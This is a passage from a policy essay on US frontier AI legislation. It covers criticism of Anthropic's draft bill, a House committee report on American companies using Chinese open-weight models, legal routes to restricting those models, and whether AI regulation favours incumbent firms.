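Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists further weaknesses. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the easiest audit. The court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could never set standards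 for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. A law that only Congress can change is poorly suited to this subject, because the number of models with any given ability grows every year.

The draft would also override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, as the FRONTIER Act mostly would. Hashim considers its rules on companies' security better than the FRONTIER Act's, and also credits it with provisions for containment failures and for AI that automates AI research. These rules govern how a company behaves, and they address theft and internal use more directly than a power to block releases does.

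Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would rewrite the part of its draft bill on state laws, which was "not precise enough". He also said the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz replied that a company circulates the bill it is asking for, and that these terms were not good even as a compromise.

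### Chinese models already in American products

Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, addressed foreign open-weight models in a report of 20 November 2026. The report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), which that committee produced jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compares Chinese models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment, years after the first warning. Models are harder to trace than network equipment because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product.

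The investigators took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. These companies had adopted Chinese models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The report's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the AI components inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

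These measures are rules on use, and they would probably reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers. They would do much less to keep a capability from attackers, who are not federal contractors. According to public reports the committees cite, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A list of AI components would not have stopped that attacker. The committees' recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defences are more relevant to such attacks.

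The chairmen also want an American open-weight programme to compete with China's. That is consistent if the danger is dependence on Beijing. But an equally capable American model would also make it easier for criminals to download a model that is skilled at hacking, unless its developers test it before release and leave out the most dangerous abilities.

American law offers few ways to ban the models themselves. Stout explains that putting a Chinese company on the Entity List, the trade blacklist, does not stop Americans from downloading what it publishes. Export rules generally don't apply to freely published software. A ban under the president's emergency economic powers would face an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 TikTok restrictions. Rules on services and purchases are more likely to survive in court.

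Such rules could also be lighter than a ban. The Trump administration has considered making companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Just Security published a proposal to test every model against one standard, whether it is open or closed, American or foreign. NIST, the federal standards agency, can't make its standards binding, but government buyers could write them into contracts, as the Pentagon did with an earlier NIST standard on protecting sensitive information. A common standard would at least be based on what a model does, but like the chairmen's ban, it would affect only buyers who care about complying.

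The House report says China has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. If China imposed such limits, its future models might spread more slowly, regardless of American law.

### Do such rules protect the biggest companies?

Opponents of rules on models often argue that such rules entrench the companies already in the lead. Much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. If audits, security staff and lawyers cost $5 million a year, that is 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget but half of a $10 million one. Stout warns that a ban on open weights would go further and give a few American firms a "legally protected moat". Anderljung and colleagues also recognised that the industry might capture its regulator.

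Secret rules add to the advantage of large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the White House framework are the big ones, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Small companies can't prepare for tests they haven't seen. Publishing the framework would remove much of this advantage without weakening the tests, although officials have a reasonable case for keeping the exact hacking exercises secret.

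Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the objection about cost with a $1 billion threshold that exempts every start-up. California's revenue threshold does much the same for the heaviest duties in SB 53. According to Stout, Ball has since joined OpenAI, but the proposal would put new duties on OpenAI and none on its smaller rivals. However, the exemption would also let a small company publish a dangerous model untested. A government could narrow this gap by testing any highly capable model free of charge before its weights go public, while keeping the expensive duties for the largest firms. This would delay small developers somewhat but cost them little.

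A different proposal would have the industry regulate itself under supervision, as American stockbrokers do. Lawfare describes an organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers, subject to appeal to a government agency and then to the federal courts. Part of the executive branch is considering the idea. Supporters of the proposal say the organisation's governance and the supervising agency would guard against regulatory capture. The leading companies would still supply much of the expertise, so the success of these safeguards depends on whether the agency has enough skilled staff to disagree with the companies.

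Regulation is unlikely to be the main reason that so few companies compete at the frontier, since training a leading model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The objection is stronger for smaller companies that reproduce last year's capabilities at a fraction of the price. A law meant to stop a fixed capability from spreading would have to cover those companies.
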